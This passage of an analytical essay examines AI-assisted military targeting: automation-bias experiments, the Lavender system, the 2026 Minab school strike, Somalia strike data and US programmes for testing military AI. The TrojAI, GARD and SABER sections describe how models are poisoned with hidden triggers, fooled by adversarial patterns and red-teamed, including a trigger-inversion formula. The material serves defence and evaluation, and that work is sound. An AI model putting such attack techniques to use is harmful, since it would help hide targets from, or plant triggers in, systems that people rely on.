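| A rescue worker is listed as an operative | Misses it | Misses it | A record of his job |

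### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias makes even a well-informed reviewer less useful. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own side or an enemy. After five practice rounds, they had 7 or 10 seconds for each of ten timed rounds. They gave an answer, usually received advice from what they believed was an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn chose at random whether the advice was correct.

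Participants changed 23 percent of their answers after receiving advice. Those with the least knowledge and experience of AI had a 20 percent chance of switching after AI advice. The chance peaked at 25 percent among people with moderate knowledge and experience and fell to 16 percent among those with the most. A little familiarity with AI may therefore make people more willing to rely on it.

Switching isn't always a mistake, however. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five in the practice rounds, barely better than chance, so they had little reason to trust their own judgement. The experiment is therefore a better measure of how much people rely on advice than of how often they are wrong to do so.

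Kahn and her colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier study who were no older than 25 and had attended university. They measured errors only in the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to work out the answer.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
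| Trials in which they switched to wrong AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Predicted rate when the AI was wrong, adjusted for skill, AI background and other differences | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Trials counted as rejecting correct AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often. They also, sensibly, changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had supposedly been extensively tested as when testing was still under way. Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the difference, but the two surveys were three years apart, and fewer than half of the cadets invited took part.

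The last row probably overstates distrust of AI. The 236 cadets each had five easy rounds, with AI advice in 44 percent of them, which comes to about 519 trials. The study counted 516, so it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet. If so, a cadet who was right from the start and kept the answer would count as having rejected correct advice.

The participants also had better conditions than those B. described. They had the aircraft in front of them and committed to an answer before seeing the AI's, whereas an officer working through a target list starts with the machine's answer. The study also couldn't measure errors of omission, in which people miss something because the machine raised no alert. Cadets taking an online survey also differ from intelligence officers in a war, so the results are weak evidence about how often real target reviewers make mistakes.

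A good record can make reviewers less careful. A 2016 review cited by Kahn and colleagues found more automation bias with systems that were constantly accurate than with systems whose accuracy varied. B. said that he and his colleagues checked more at first but stopped doing so once Lavender seemed to be right most of the time. GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) describes a US Army artillery targeter who told Katrina Manson that he began as a sceptic but came to approve targets with little idea of why the machine had flagged them. Kraus quotes a passage from Manson's book in which an officer recalls agreeing with the algorithm in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." Neither account shows how many of the targets were wrong.

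Distrusting machines can be just as dangerous. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after its crew rejected the combat system's correct identification of the plane as civilian, according to Kahn and colleagues. In 2003 the opposite happened, when errors in the Patriot missile's automated identification contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Telling reviewers to be more sceptical would therefore prevent some errors and cause others, so they need a way to find out when the machine is wrong.

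### What an independent check needs

An independent check starts with evidence that the model did not use, such as a record of the man's job or a recent report from someone who knows him. A file that an officer opened because Lavender had marked the man doesn't count as independent evidence, since it may only repeat Lavender's output. The reviewer should also record a judgement before seeing the score, as the participants in the experiments did.

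Checking 37,000 names for 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours. Spending half an hour on each to find such evidence would take 18,500 hours, or about 18 days for 100 analysts working ten hours a day. That is a long time in a war, but not impossible. Before the war, officers cross-checked the evidence on each human target and found out where he lived and when he was home, but their lists contained only a few dozen senior commanders.

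One of Abraham's sources defended the shortcut, saying that a junior militant wasn't worth an officer's time and that the army had to accept the machine's margin of error. B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Grief and anger can distort judgement, as B. suggests, but people under the same pressures had also chosen Lavender's labels and threshold. The army could have kept the machine's list and had someone check each name against other evidence.

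A reviewer with good evidence and enough time still needs the authority to refuse. The officials who stopped the boarding of the Chinese ship had that authority, but B. described superiors who shouted for more targets. If commanders judge officers by the number of targets they approve, every refusal counts against them. A refused name should stay off the list until new evidence arrives, so that another officer can't approve it on the same evidence.

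An army can test how well its human review works by secretly adding names it knows to be wrong to the list and removing them before any strike. The planted names should resemble the machine's real mistakes, such as rescue workers and men with borrowed phones. If reviewers approve 80 of 100 planted names, they are catching a fifth of the errors. At a catch rate of 80%, only 740 of the 3,700 wrong names would get through. A second check with the same success rate would leave 148, provided it used different evidence and did not miss the same people.

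Records of past strikes can't replace such a test if the army assumes that its targets were correct. TRT Haber's *Soykırımcı İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze'deki kitlesel yıkımını sistematik hale*, a hostile account from Turkey's state broadcaster, cites a later +972 investigation which found that when a strike killed someone the algorithm had marked, the army recorded that person as a terrorist. If that is true, a rescue worker marked and killed by mistake would appear in the records as a success, and could later enter the training data as a militant.

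## The Minab school strike, the Somalia record and the comparison with human analysis

Armies were killing the wrong people because of bad intelligence long before they had AI systems such as Lavender or Maven. Judging whether AI makes this more or less common would require comparing AI-assisted analysis with the human analysis it replaces, using similar targets and the same definition of an error. Nobody has published such a comparison. The closest substitutes are reporting on a US strike that destroyed an Iranian school in 2026 and a count of US strikes in Somalia before and after Project Maven was introduced there.

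### A school on file as a naval base

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The school stood on land that had been part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, Iran's most powerful military force, and US intelligence still listed the site as a Guard facility.

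The fullest account of the cause is *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times and based partly on interviews with officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry. By 2017, walls and separate entrances divided the school from the base. A 2018 satellite image shows a football pitch and play markings. An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but logged them in a system that was not connected to the main target database. That database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

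The uncorrected entry went into the Maven Smart System with other possible targets, and the site became a recommended target for the first day. According to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, confidence in the site's military label then stayed high through every human review. The reviewers had no independent reason to doubt the label.

### Whether software would have noticed

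In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, a Semafor article published in March, Albergotti (2026) argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake. His sources, former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, blamed the people who had compiled the target list. The school appeared in Iranian business listings, and he suggested that a closer look at satellite imagery, or even an internet search, could have prevented the strike.

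The military has software that compares old and new satellite images pixel by pixel. But reviewers commonly request a comparison only after noticing an anomaly, so the software doesn't help when nobody sees anything odd about a target. It isn't known whether anyone requested a comparison in this case.

The comparison also depends on the age of the older image. The Decoder cites a New York Times report that the imagery used for the target was seven years old, so it would date from about 2019. The school already had its walls and playground by then, so comparing that image with a new one might have shown little change. The software would have needed an image from before the conversion. Even then, it might only have flagged new walls, which militaries also build at bases, and someone would still have had to recognise the site as a school.

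Searching public maps and listings looks more promising. Suppose software searched them for 1,000 targets and flagged 50 because a school, clinic or shop seemed to be at the same address. An analyst spending half an hour on each could check all 50 in 25 hours. An enemy could register a missile depot as a school, so a listing doesn't prove that a site is civilian, but it is a good reason for an analyst to check the site.

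Since the strike, Palantir has added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the function had already caught some anomalies. This supports Albergotti's view that software can help, although nobody has published how many errors the function misses.

Before the strike, some staff at US Central Command had expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence. Palantir says it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". Staff who expect a warning may take the absence of one as proof that the system has checked the intelligence, which is a form of automation bias.

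### How much was due to speed

The officials also blamed the schedule. The Trump administration wanted an overwhelming first strike, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours. Staff in earlier conflicts had spent hours preparing lists of proposed targets, but Maven reduced much of that work to several minutes.

Haste can't be the whole explanation, because the wrong entry had gone uncorrected for years when nobody was in a hurry. The schedule didn't rule out a basic check either. If an analyst spends ten minutes per target checking a recent image and searching the internet, 1,000 targets take about 167 hours, or one ten-hour day for 17 analysts.

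The Pentagon had cut the staff best suited to that work. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had reduced its teams for preventing civilian harm by roughly 90 percent, to fewer than 20 people, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. No team member reviewed the Minab site, partly because the military had decided not to involve them in planning. Such reviews were not mandatory but had become routine in recent years. It is unclear whether a review would have exposed the mistake.

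Albergotti and the officials involved in the inquiry agree that people had left a false record in place. The officials add that Maven helped move the record quickly towards a strike, and that some of its users trusted it to catch errors. David Petraeus, a former CIA director quoted in NDTV's *'Human Pulled The Trigger, Machine Helped'*, believes that a person made the final decision, and nothing in these accounts contradicts him. The same record could have led to the same strike without Maven. But a slower campaign might have reached the school on the tenth day instead of the first, or not at all, and someone would have had longer to find the analyst's note.

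The Pentagon's inquiry began in March. CNN later reported that the military had delayed an intelligence review of the strike (cited in The Jerusalem Post, *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*). Lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The inquiry had been nearly complete for several months by September, but the Pentagon had still not released its findings in late November.

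In September a United Nations fact-finding mission blamed the United States for not taking every possible step to check the target, according to the Los Angeles Times. The mission found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime. The duty to verify a target applies whether a person or a program proposed it.

### Strikes in Somalia before and after Maven

A single strike can't show whether AI makes such errors more common. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), published in November 2026 by Airwars, a British organisation that records civilian harm, compares US strikes in Somalia in the two years before and the two years after December 2017, when Maven's detectors arrived at an air base there. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the figures. Deaths per strike are calculated from the first two rows of the table.

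| | Two years before | Two years after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 |
| Civilian deaths, minimum | 25 | 79 | 3.2 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 |
| Strikes that reportedly harmed civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 | At least 1.4 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so about 35 of the 54 additional deaths came from more strikes and about 19 from more deaths per strike.

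Shabibi notes that an increase in strikes fits Maven's goals, which include finding more targets. But the surge started before Maven arrived. President Trump declared southern Somalia an "area of active hostilities" in spring 2017. According to Amnesty International figures published by SpaceWar, US forces carried out 34 strikes in the rest of that year and 47 in 2018. That is nearly four a month in both periods, so the pace hardly changed when Maven arrived. It rose to 12 a month in early 2019, more than a year later.

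The declaration also loosened the rules. Previously, commanders had needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. Oladipo (2026), in *Why US airstrikes in Somalia are reaching record levels under Trump*, adds that the Pentagon let lower-ranking commanders approve strikes. Looser rules could increase both the number of strikes and the deaths per strike, even without AI. The change came about nine months before Maven, so the study's "before" period mixes strikes under strict and loose rules. The War Horse describes an earlier loosening in 2016, also within that period.

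Chance could explain some of the difference in harm per strike. About nine of 64 strikes (one in seven) were harmful, compared with about 31 of 153 (one in five). If the true share of harmful strikes had stayed the same, a gap at least this large, in either direction, would appear about one time in four.

The ratio also depends on how people recorded deaths. The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* (2020) reports that Airwars published its count for Somalia in 2020. The count goes back to 2007, so researchers probably had to reconstruct many of the older strikes from whatever local reports survived. Missing the same share of deaths in both periods would not change the ratio, but if they missed a larger share of the early ones, part of the increase is not real.

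Other organisations reached very different totals. Defense One's *The Hidden Damage of Trump's Secret War in Somalia* (2019) reports that New America, a US think tank, counted between 2 and 18 civilian casualties from 2017 to the autumn of 2019. The study's minimum for a similar period is 79 deaths.

Airwars' own totals depend on how strong the evidence must be for an incident to count. Its *US Forces in Somalia* gives 91 to 167 deaths since 2007 for incidents with fair evidence or US confirmation, and 244 to 407 for all allegations. The study's minimum for four years alone is 104, so the study seems to include some of the weaker claims. The US military has confirmed five deaths.

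### What the Somalia figures can say about precision

Shabibi's *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), The Intercept's version of the study, concludes there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war. If Maven's early models had made strikes much safer and nothing else had changed, deaths per strike should have fallen, but they rose by about a third.

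But other things did change, so the figures can't rule out a benefit from Maven. Suppose Maven reduced deaths per strike by 30 percent while looser rules raised them by 90 percent. Deaths per strike would then be 0.7 × 1.9 = 1.33 times as high, which matches the increase of a third that the study found. The result would be the same if Maven had no effect and the looser rules raised deaths per strike by a third.

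The study also can't separate strikes in which Maven played a part from the rest, because the Pentagon rarely discloses when it did. The first analysts in Somalia soon stopped using the software, so it may have been irrelevant to many of the 153 strikes. If Maven helped with one strike in ten and prevented every civilian death in those strikes, the overall rate would fall by only a tenth. The detectors were also early versions that did badly in unfamiliar terrain, so their record is weak evidence of how well current ones work.

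Better detection can increase harm. During the US raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria in 2019, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Shabibi links this to a strike in which a farm labourer named Barakat lost his right arm and two of his friends were killed. The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm. If Shabibi is right, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, and the error was in deciding that the people inside were a threat. They would probably have driven home if Maven had also missed the vehicle.

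The Pentagon could learn more by comparing strikes with and without Maven in the same country and months and under the same rules, though even this could mislead if commanders used Maven mainly for the hardest targets. The Pentagon can evidently establish AI's role in at least some cases. When Airwars and The Independent asked about a strike in February 2024, Central Command replied that an investigation had found no indication that AI was used.

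### Thirteen thousand targets

There are far better figures for speed. CSIS says the more than 1,000 targets on the first day in Iran were a tenfold increase over what was possible before the Maven Smart System, but it doesn't show how it calculated the earlier level. Ekonomist's *İran'dan BM'ye "Askeri yapay zeka" çağrısı* reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in a sworn statement that the system enabled US forces to direct more than 2,000 munitions at 2,000 targets in 96 hours.

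Sources differ slightly on the later total. Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* gives the administration's count as 11,000 targets by the 32nd day, while O'Connor writes that the figure reached 13,000 after one month. The official count mentioned earlier, 13,000 in 38 days, is more consistent with the 11,000 figure, since both work out to about 340 targets a day.

Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said that planning about 1,000 targets for the 2003 invasion of Iraq took 50 to 100 people six months, whereas in Iran one person did the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks. By those numbers, the planner in Iran handled more than 1,000 times as many targets per week as each planner in 2003. Working twelve hours a day, that person would have had about five minutes per target. Palantir sells the system, so these figures are better evidence of what the company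 wants to be known for than of how targeting worked.

The number of mistakes depends on volume as well as accuracy:

wrong targets = targets struck × error rate.

If AI lets an army strike ten times as many targets, the error rate has to fall to a tenth of its old level to keep the number of mistakes constant. The error rates below are invented, since nobody has published real ones.

| | Targets struck | Error rate | Wrong targets |
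|---|---|---|---|
| People alone, 38 days | 1,300 | 5% | 65 |
| People with AI, 38 days | 13,000 | 2% | 260 |
| People alone, 380 days | 13,000 | 5% | 650 |

In this example, AI cuts the error rate by more than half, but the army hits four times as many wrong targets in the same 38 days. If the army would have struck the same 13,000 targets more slowly without AI, then AI prevents 390 mistakes. The comparison depends on whether AI brings forward strikes that would have happened later or adds strikes that would never have happened. A longer war can also kill civilians in other ways, and a shorter target list might have been enough to achieve the same aims.

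In Iran the extra strikes don't seem to have brought a quick victory. Nearly nine months after the first attack, Iran was still striking US forces, and few oil tankers were risking the Strait of Hormuz. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems had largely done what they were programmed to do. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, said leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". His reading of the war so far is plausible, but we can't tell from it how the war would have gone with fewer strikes.

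Working as programmed is also a low standard. Maven was built to pass on records of naval facilities, so it passed on a record that listed a school as one.

Human analysis has also led to fatal mistakes. In August 2021 a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians after a misidentification, and the Pentagon responded by building up the teams that Hegseth later cut. Larry Lewis, the former government adviser, told O'Connor that in his experience civilian casualties often came from "false assumptions that go unchallenged". He said AI can speed up that kind of error if it merely copies the way the military already works. He added that militaries rarely ask developers for features to prevent civilian harm, so they don't get them.

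## Programmes to test and harden military AI before use

Testing can reveal some of these failures before anyone relies on the system. The Air Force learned that its missile detector was badly overconfident by trying it on images with known answers. A similar test in snow would probably have exposed the weakness that Maven's users discovered in Ukraine. Testing is much less likely to reveal a hidden trigger that only an opponent knows, or a trick that nobody has invented yet. US research agencies have spent years on these harder cases.

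### GARD and computed attacks

DARPA launched Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) in 2019. At the time, researchers designed defences to stop specific attacks chosen in advance, according to DARPA (2019). GARD therefore developed Armory, a testbed in which researchers can run the same attacks on different defences and vary the conditions (DARPA, 2021). It uses a software library of attacks that includes adversarial patterns and data poisoning. GARD also uses a public collection of real-world attacks with printed patterns, according to ExecutiveGov (2021).

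DARPA passed GARD's tools to the Pentagon's AI office in 2024, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024). The tools gave the office better ways to test models, but the handover doesn't show that anyone has used them on Maven. A testbed can also test only against attacks that someone has programmed into it. Bruce Draper, who managed GARD, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that techniques for defending trained models were as new as the attacks.

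Some defences come with a mathematical guarantee. In one method, a model classifies the same picture many times, each time seeing only a narrow strip of it, and the most common answer wins. Let n₁ be the votes for the winning label, n₂ the votes for the runner-up, and k the largest number of strips that a pattern of a given size can touch. The pattern can't change the result if

n₁ − n₂ > 2k.

Suppose there are 100 strips, a pattern can touch at most 10 of them, and the vote is 65 to 35 for "launcher". The attacker can switch at most 10 votes, which still leaves 55 to 45. The guarantee doesn't cover a larger pattern or a net over the whole vehicle, and "launcher" may still be the wrong answer. *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter of a National Academies study for the US Air Force, notes that guaranteed defences have worked only in restricted cases, tend to reduce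 ordinary performance and often need a lot of computing, though newer model designs lessen these drawbacks.

### TrojAI and hidden triggers

TrojAI, which IARPA started in 2020, dealt with models that somebody might already have poisoned. An army that downloads a model or buys one from a contractor often can't inspect the training data, so the researchers looked for signs of tampering in the finished model. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes the results.

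Testers at NIST, the US standards agency, and other institutions prepared clean models and models with a hidden trigger, such as a small patch in an image or a phrase in a text. Research teams wrote programs to tell them apart, and the testers ran these programs on models the teams had not seen. Some programs looked for statistical oddities in a model's parameters, which is quick but works poorly on large models. The more successful approach, trigger inversion, tries to reconstruct the trigger. In simplified form, the program picks a wrong answer y* and searches for the smallest change T that makes the model give that answer for many different inputs:

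T* = argmin_T [ Σ L(f(x_i ⊕ T), y*) + λ|T| ].

Here f is the model, x_i a clean input, L the penalty when the model's answer differs from y*, |T| the size of the change, and λ the weight given to keeping it small. If a tiny patch makes the model label almost every tank a "lorry", somebody may have planted it.

An attacker computes an adversarial pattern in much the same way, so the search also finds weak spots in clean models. Reese and colleagues give the example of a model that has learned to associate cows with grass. Such accidental shortcuts caused false alarms throughout the programme, but finding one is useful because an opponent could exploit it.

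In one round with language models, four teams' best programs separated poisoned from clean models perfectly. The triggers in that round worked more than 95 percent of the time. When the testers tried the same programs on 12 models with less dependable triggers, the results varied, and the worst program did about as well as guessing. That sample is small, and in an earlier round with question-answering models, detection was only slightly worse for less dependable triggers. Still, an opponent may accept a trigger that hides a launcher one time in three, and such a trigger needs fewer poisoned examples.

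A model's owner may know that it has a trigger without knowing what the trigger looks like. In a 2024 competition, one TrojAI team's program turned suspected triggers into pictures, and people tried to pick each trigger from a list of eight. Of those people, 92 percent correctly identified a clownfish patch, but only 5 percent identified an elephant-skin texture, fewer than expected from guessing.

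Removing a trigger is also an unsolved problem. The methods TrojAI tried can weaken a trigger, but defenders can't be sure they have removed it completely. The programme did little work on models with more than seven billion parameters. Reese and colleagues call today's largest language models an unsolved security challenge, partly because they accept too many inputs to search. TrojAI's best results are therefore weak evidence about the commercial chatbots that analysts now use.

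### SABER and attacks on systems in service

DARPA's Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) aims to build a team that attacks military AI systems as an enemy would. Researchers have mostly tried such attacks in conditions far more controlled than a battlefield, and DARPA describes the risks to deployed systems as "largely unknown". The outdoor evidence on printed patterns is similarly limited, since it comes from a handful of vehicles and low-flying drones.

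Nathaniel Bastian, the Army lieutenant colonel who manages SABER, told DARPA that nobody had fully explored how an enemy could combine different attacks. For example, an enemy might steal a detector by hacking a contractor, use it to compute a pattern that hides a vehicle from the detector, and jam the radar that would otherwise have revealed the vehicle. Testing the detector, the network and the radar separately could miss this.

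The plan starts with four months of preparation, followed by four exercises over nine months, according to AFCEA. The exercises are meant to set baseline measurements for attackers and defenders, and include repeated tests on uncrewed ground vehicles. DARPA's solicitation covers autonomous systems on the ground and in the air. These documents describe plans and report no findings, and even good results would reveal little about a language model that summarises intelligence reports.

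### How to test the launcher detector

Armed forces traditionally test equipment in two stages. Developers first check that it meets its specification, and then ordinary users try to complete a mission with it in realistic conditions. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) argues that AI blurs this division, because systems keep changing after release. The committee found that the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for testing and maintaining AI. It was certain that models in service would meet conditions missing from their training data, so a useful test has to find where a system stops working.

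A test of the launcher detector from the earlier examples would begin with a written statement of where the military will use it, in which months, with which camera and for which decision. The decision matters because a targeting system may need high precision, while a surveillance system may need high recall. Writing this down can reveal that nobody has prepared the detector for winter. A unit could still take the detector to another country later, but it could see from the statement that the detector hasn't been tested in those conditions.

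The testers then hold back every image from certain provinces and seasons, so that the developers can't train on them. Finally, an independent team tries to hide launchers from the detector. Invented results might look like this:

| Test condition | Launchers | Found | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar province, summer | 100 | 90 | 90% |
| New province, summer | 40 | 30 | 75% |
| New province, winter | 30 | 12 | 40% |
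| New province, summer, launchers hidden by the independent team | 20 | 2 | 10% |

Overall recall is 71 percent, which is a poor guide to performance in winter and a worse one to performance against an enemy who hides. None of the rows covers a dust storm. The samples are also small, so finding 12 of 30 launchers is compatible with a true recall anywhere from about 23 to 59 percent.

The independent team should have a copy of the detector, as well as nets, cardboard and dummy launchers, since simple tricks may work better than computed ones. The National Academies committee doubted that attacks requiring full access to a model would be practical against well-protected systems, though it acknowledged that an attack computed on one model can work on another. A second trial, in which the team knows only as much as an enemy is likely to know, would show how much secrecy helps. Neither trial will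 reveal a trick the team doesn't think of. If the developers then harden the detector, the testers have to repeat the tests in the other rows, because the committee found that greater resistance to attack often comes with worse ordinary performance.

To measure calibration, the testers sort the alerts into groups with similar confidence scores and calculate

calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) × |a_b − c_b|,

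where n_b is the number of alerts in group b, N the total number of alerts, a_b the share of the group that is correct, and c_b its average score. Suppose the winter test produced 100 alerts. Forty scored about 0.9, and 8 of them were correct. Sixty scored about 0.6, and 4 were correct. The error is 0.4 × 0.70 + 0.6 × 0.53, or about 0.6, so the scores are 60 percentage points too high on average. This result warns users not to rely on the scores in winter. It doesn't measure how many launchers the detector missed, and it could change if launchers were rarer than in the test.

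The next test includes the analysts who will use the detector, working at the speed that the military expects in war. If p is the detector's precision, r the share of correct alerts that analysts wrongly reject, and c the share of false alerts that they catch, then

share of alerts handled correctly = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)c.

If 90 percent of a system's alerts are correct, analysts who reject 5 percent of the correct alerts and catch 20 percent of the false ones handle 87.5 percent of all alerts correctly. Accepting every alert would score 90 percent. To beat that while still rejecting 5 percent of the correct alerts, they would have to catch more than 45 percent of the false ones. This count treats a missed launcher and a strike on a milk tanker as equally bad, so testers should report the two errors separately. Analysts may also take more care in a test than they do after six months of mostly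 correct alerts. The committee found that the Air Force had no standard way to measure how well people and AI systems work together.

After release, the military still has to look for missed launchers. In the first launcher example, the detector missed 10 launchers among the 19,711 vehicles it didn't flag in familiar conditions, and 60 among the 19,363 it didn't flag in changed conditions. A random sample of 1,000 unflagged vehicles would contain, on average, about half a launcher in familiar conditions and three in changed conditions, a difference too small to rely on. A sample of 5,000 would contain about 2.5 in familiar conditions and 15.5 in changed conditions, but checking it would take about 42 hours at 30 seconds per vehicle.

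Some makers of self-driving cars save effort by recording the moments when the driver and the AI disagree. The military could do the same with its analysts, but this would not catch a detector's errors in images that no analyst has looked at. Automatic monitors can raise an alarm when performance falls, and the committee suggests testing them with a simulated attack. The monitors would probably fail to detect a hidden trigger that appears on a single vehicle.

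### Why a system can pass and still fail

The independent team found one way to cut recall to 10 percent, and after the test an enemy has months to look for others. The committee therefore suggests considering "battle reserve" models, which a military would keep hidden until it needed them. This would prevent an enemy from studying a reserve detector in advance, but the military would also have no field experience with it.

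Updates also make test results out of date. The 18th Airborne Corps worked in 90-day development cycles. If a full test took six months, developers could release two newer versions before the result for the first one was ready. A version retrained for snow may also do worse in the desert. Testers can automatically rerun old tests on each new version, but developers who see the results every time may start to tune the model to those tests. Teams in TrojAI similarly tuned their detection programs too closely to individual rounds. Testers therefore need a steady supply of images that the developers have never seen.

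An update can also damage calibration. The committee cites OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, whose stated confidence matched its accuracy much less well after OpenAI added guardrails. Retraining on battlefield images adds another risk, because the enemy decides what some of those images show.

### Fewer testers and faster adoption

The Pentagon now has fewer people to oversee such tests. Its Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation checks independently whether new weapons work before troops receive them. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office cut in May 2025 from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30. The number had risen to 45 by September 2025, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). In his memo ordering the reorganisation (2025),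 Hegseth said a review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions".

The office's oversight list shrank from 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, though some of those removed had finished testing or been cancelled. In February 2026 the list covered only 15 of about 110 programmes on a fast-track purchasing route, and staff feared that the armed services could use this route to avoid legally required tests. Staff also said in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) that they had to supervise programmes outside their expertise, and that this raised the risk of troops receiving systems with unrecorded faults. GAO did not report any case of this happening.

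Outsiders can now see less of the office's work. On 30 July 2026 its director, Amy Henninger, restricted access to 25 years of unclassified annual reports, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026). The Pentagon argued that adversaries could use AI to combine details from the reports into profiles of US weaknesses. This updates the argument for keeping Maven's test data secret, but adversaries could already have copied the reports, which had been public for years. Two Democratic lawmakers demanded an explanation, and Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) notes that the law requires the office to publish the reports online.

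The office that promotes responsible use of AI is also short of staff. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports from another GAO study that the office had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. *GAO* (The Vanguard USA, 2026), which summarises press coverage of that study, reports that 29 of the 64 measures in the Pentagon's plan for responsible AI were unfinished in April. The Pentagon agreed with GAO that it should address the staffing problem, but officials did not expect to fill the posts during a restructuring.

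In January, the Department of War (2026), as the administration calls the Pentagon, issued an AI strategy that puts speed first. "Speed wins," it says, as quoted in GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. The strategy creates a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement that slows the delivery of AI, unless a law imposes it. The board can't waive testing that Congress has required, but it could waive many of the Pentagon's own rules.

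Public rules for checking AI-assisted intelligence are much less clear than those for weapons. A 2023 Pentagon directive, which the National Academies quote, requires the testing office to evaluate whether the autonomous weapons it oversees have passed rigorous tests, including tests of "potential adversary action". A chatbot that drafts an intelligence report is not a weapon, and the government has no single standard for checking its output, according to CNN's sources on the incident with the Chinese ship.

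### Fielding early or testing first

Supporters of early fielding argue that delay is dangerous too. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research and engineering chief, believes the military has used too little AI in the past. Hegseth has said that the Pentagon now treats obstacles in testing and evaluation as "operational risks", as quoted in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. In a November 2025 speech, he said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk."

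Maven's recovery in Ukraine supports part of this argument. Models in service are certain to meet unfamiliar conditions, so an army that waited for a complete test would never use them.

But users learn only from the mistakes they notice, and they rarely notice a missed launcher. Early mistakes can also kill people who had no say in the experiment. The Stimson Center's *Gutting Military Testing Office May Be the Deadliest Move Yet* predicts that faulty weapons will eventually cost far more than the $300 million a year that Hegseth hoped to save by cutting the test office. The saving is small enough that a few failed programmes could wipe it out.

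The right choice also depends on when the test takes place. A four-week delay for testing loses about 4 percent of a system's benefit if the military would otherwise use it for two years, but two thirds if the war lasts six weeks. Testing before a war therefore loses much less of the benefit than testing during one. The armed forces can do most of the testing in peacetime, including tests in new terrain, attacks on the system by an independent team and trials with analysts.

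For conditions that appear only in war, the military could run a detector alongside its existing analysis for a few days without letting anyone act on the alerts. In Ukraine, this would quickly have revealed the tanks without boxes. But a launcher that only the detector found could fire in the meantime. The military could reduce that risk by letting analysts take a second look at alerts from the first day, while holding back any strike that depends on an alert until testers have measured the detector's errors in that place.
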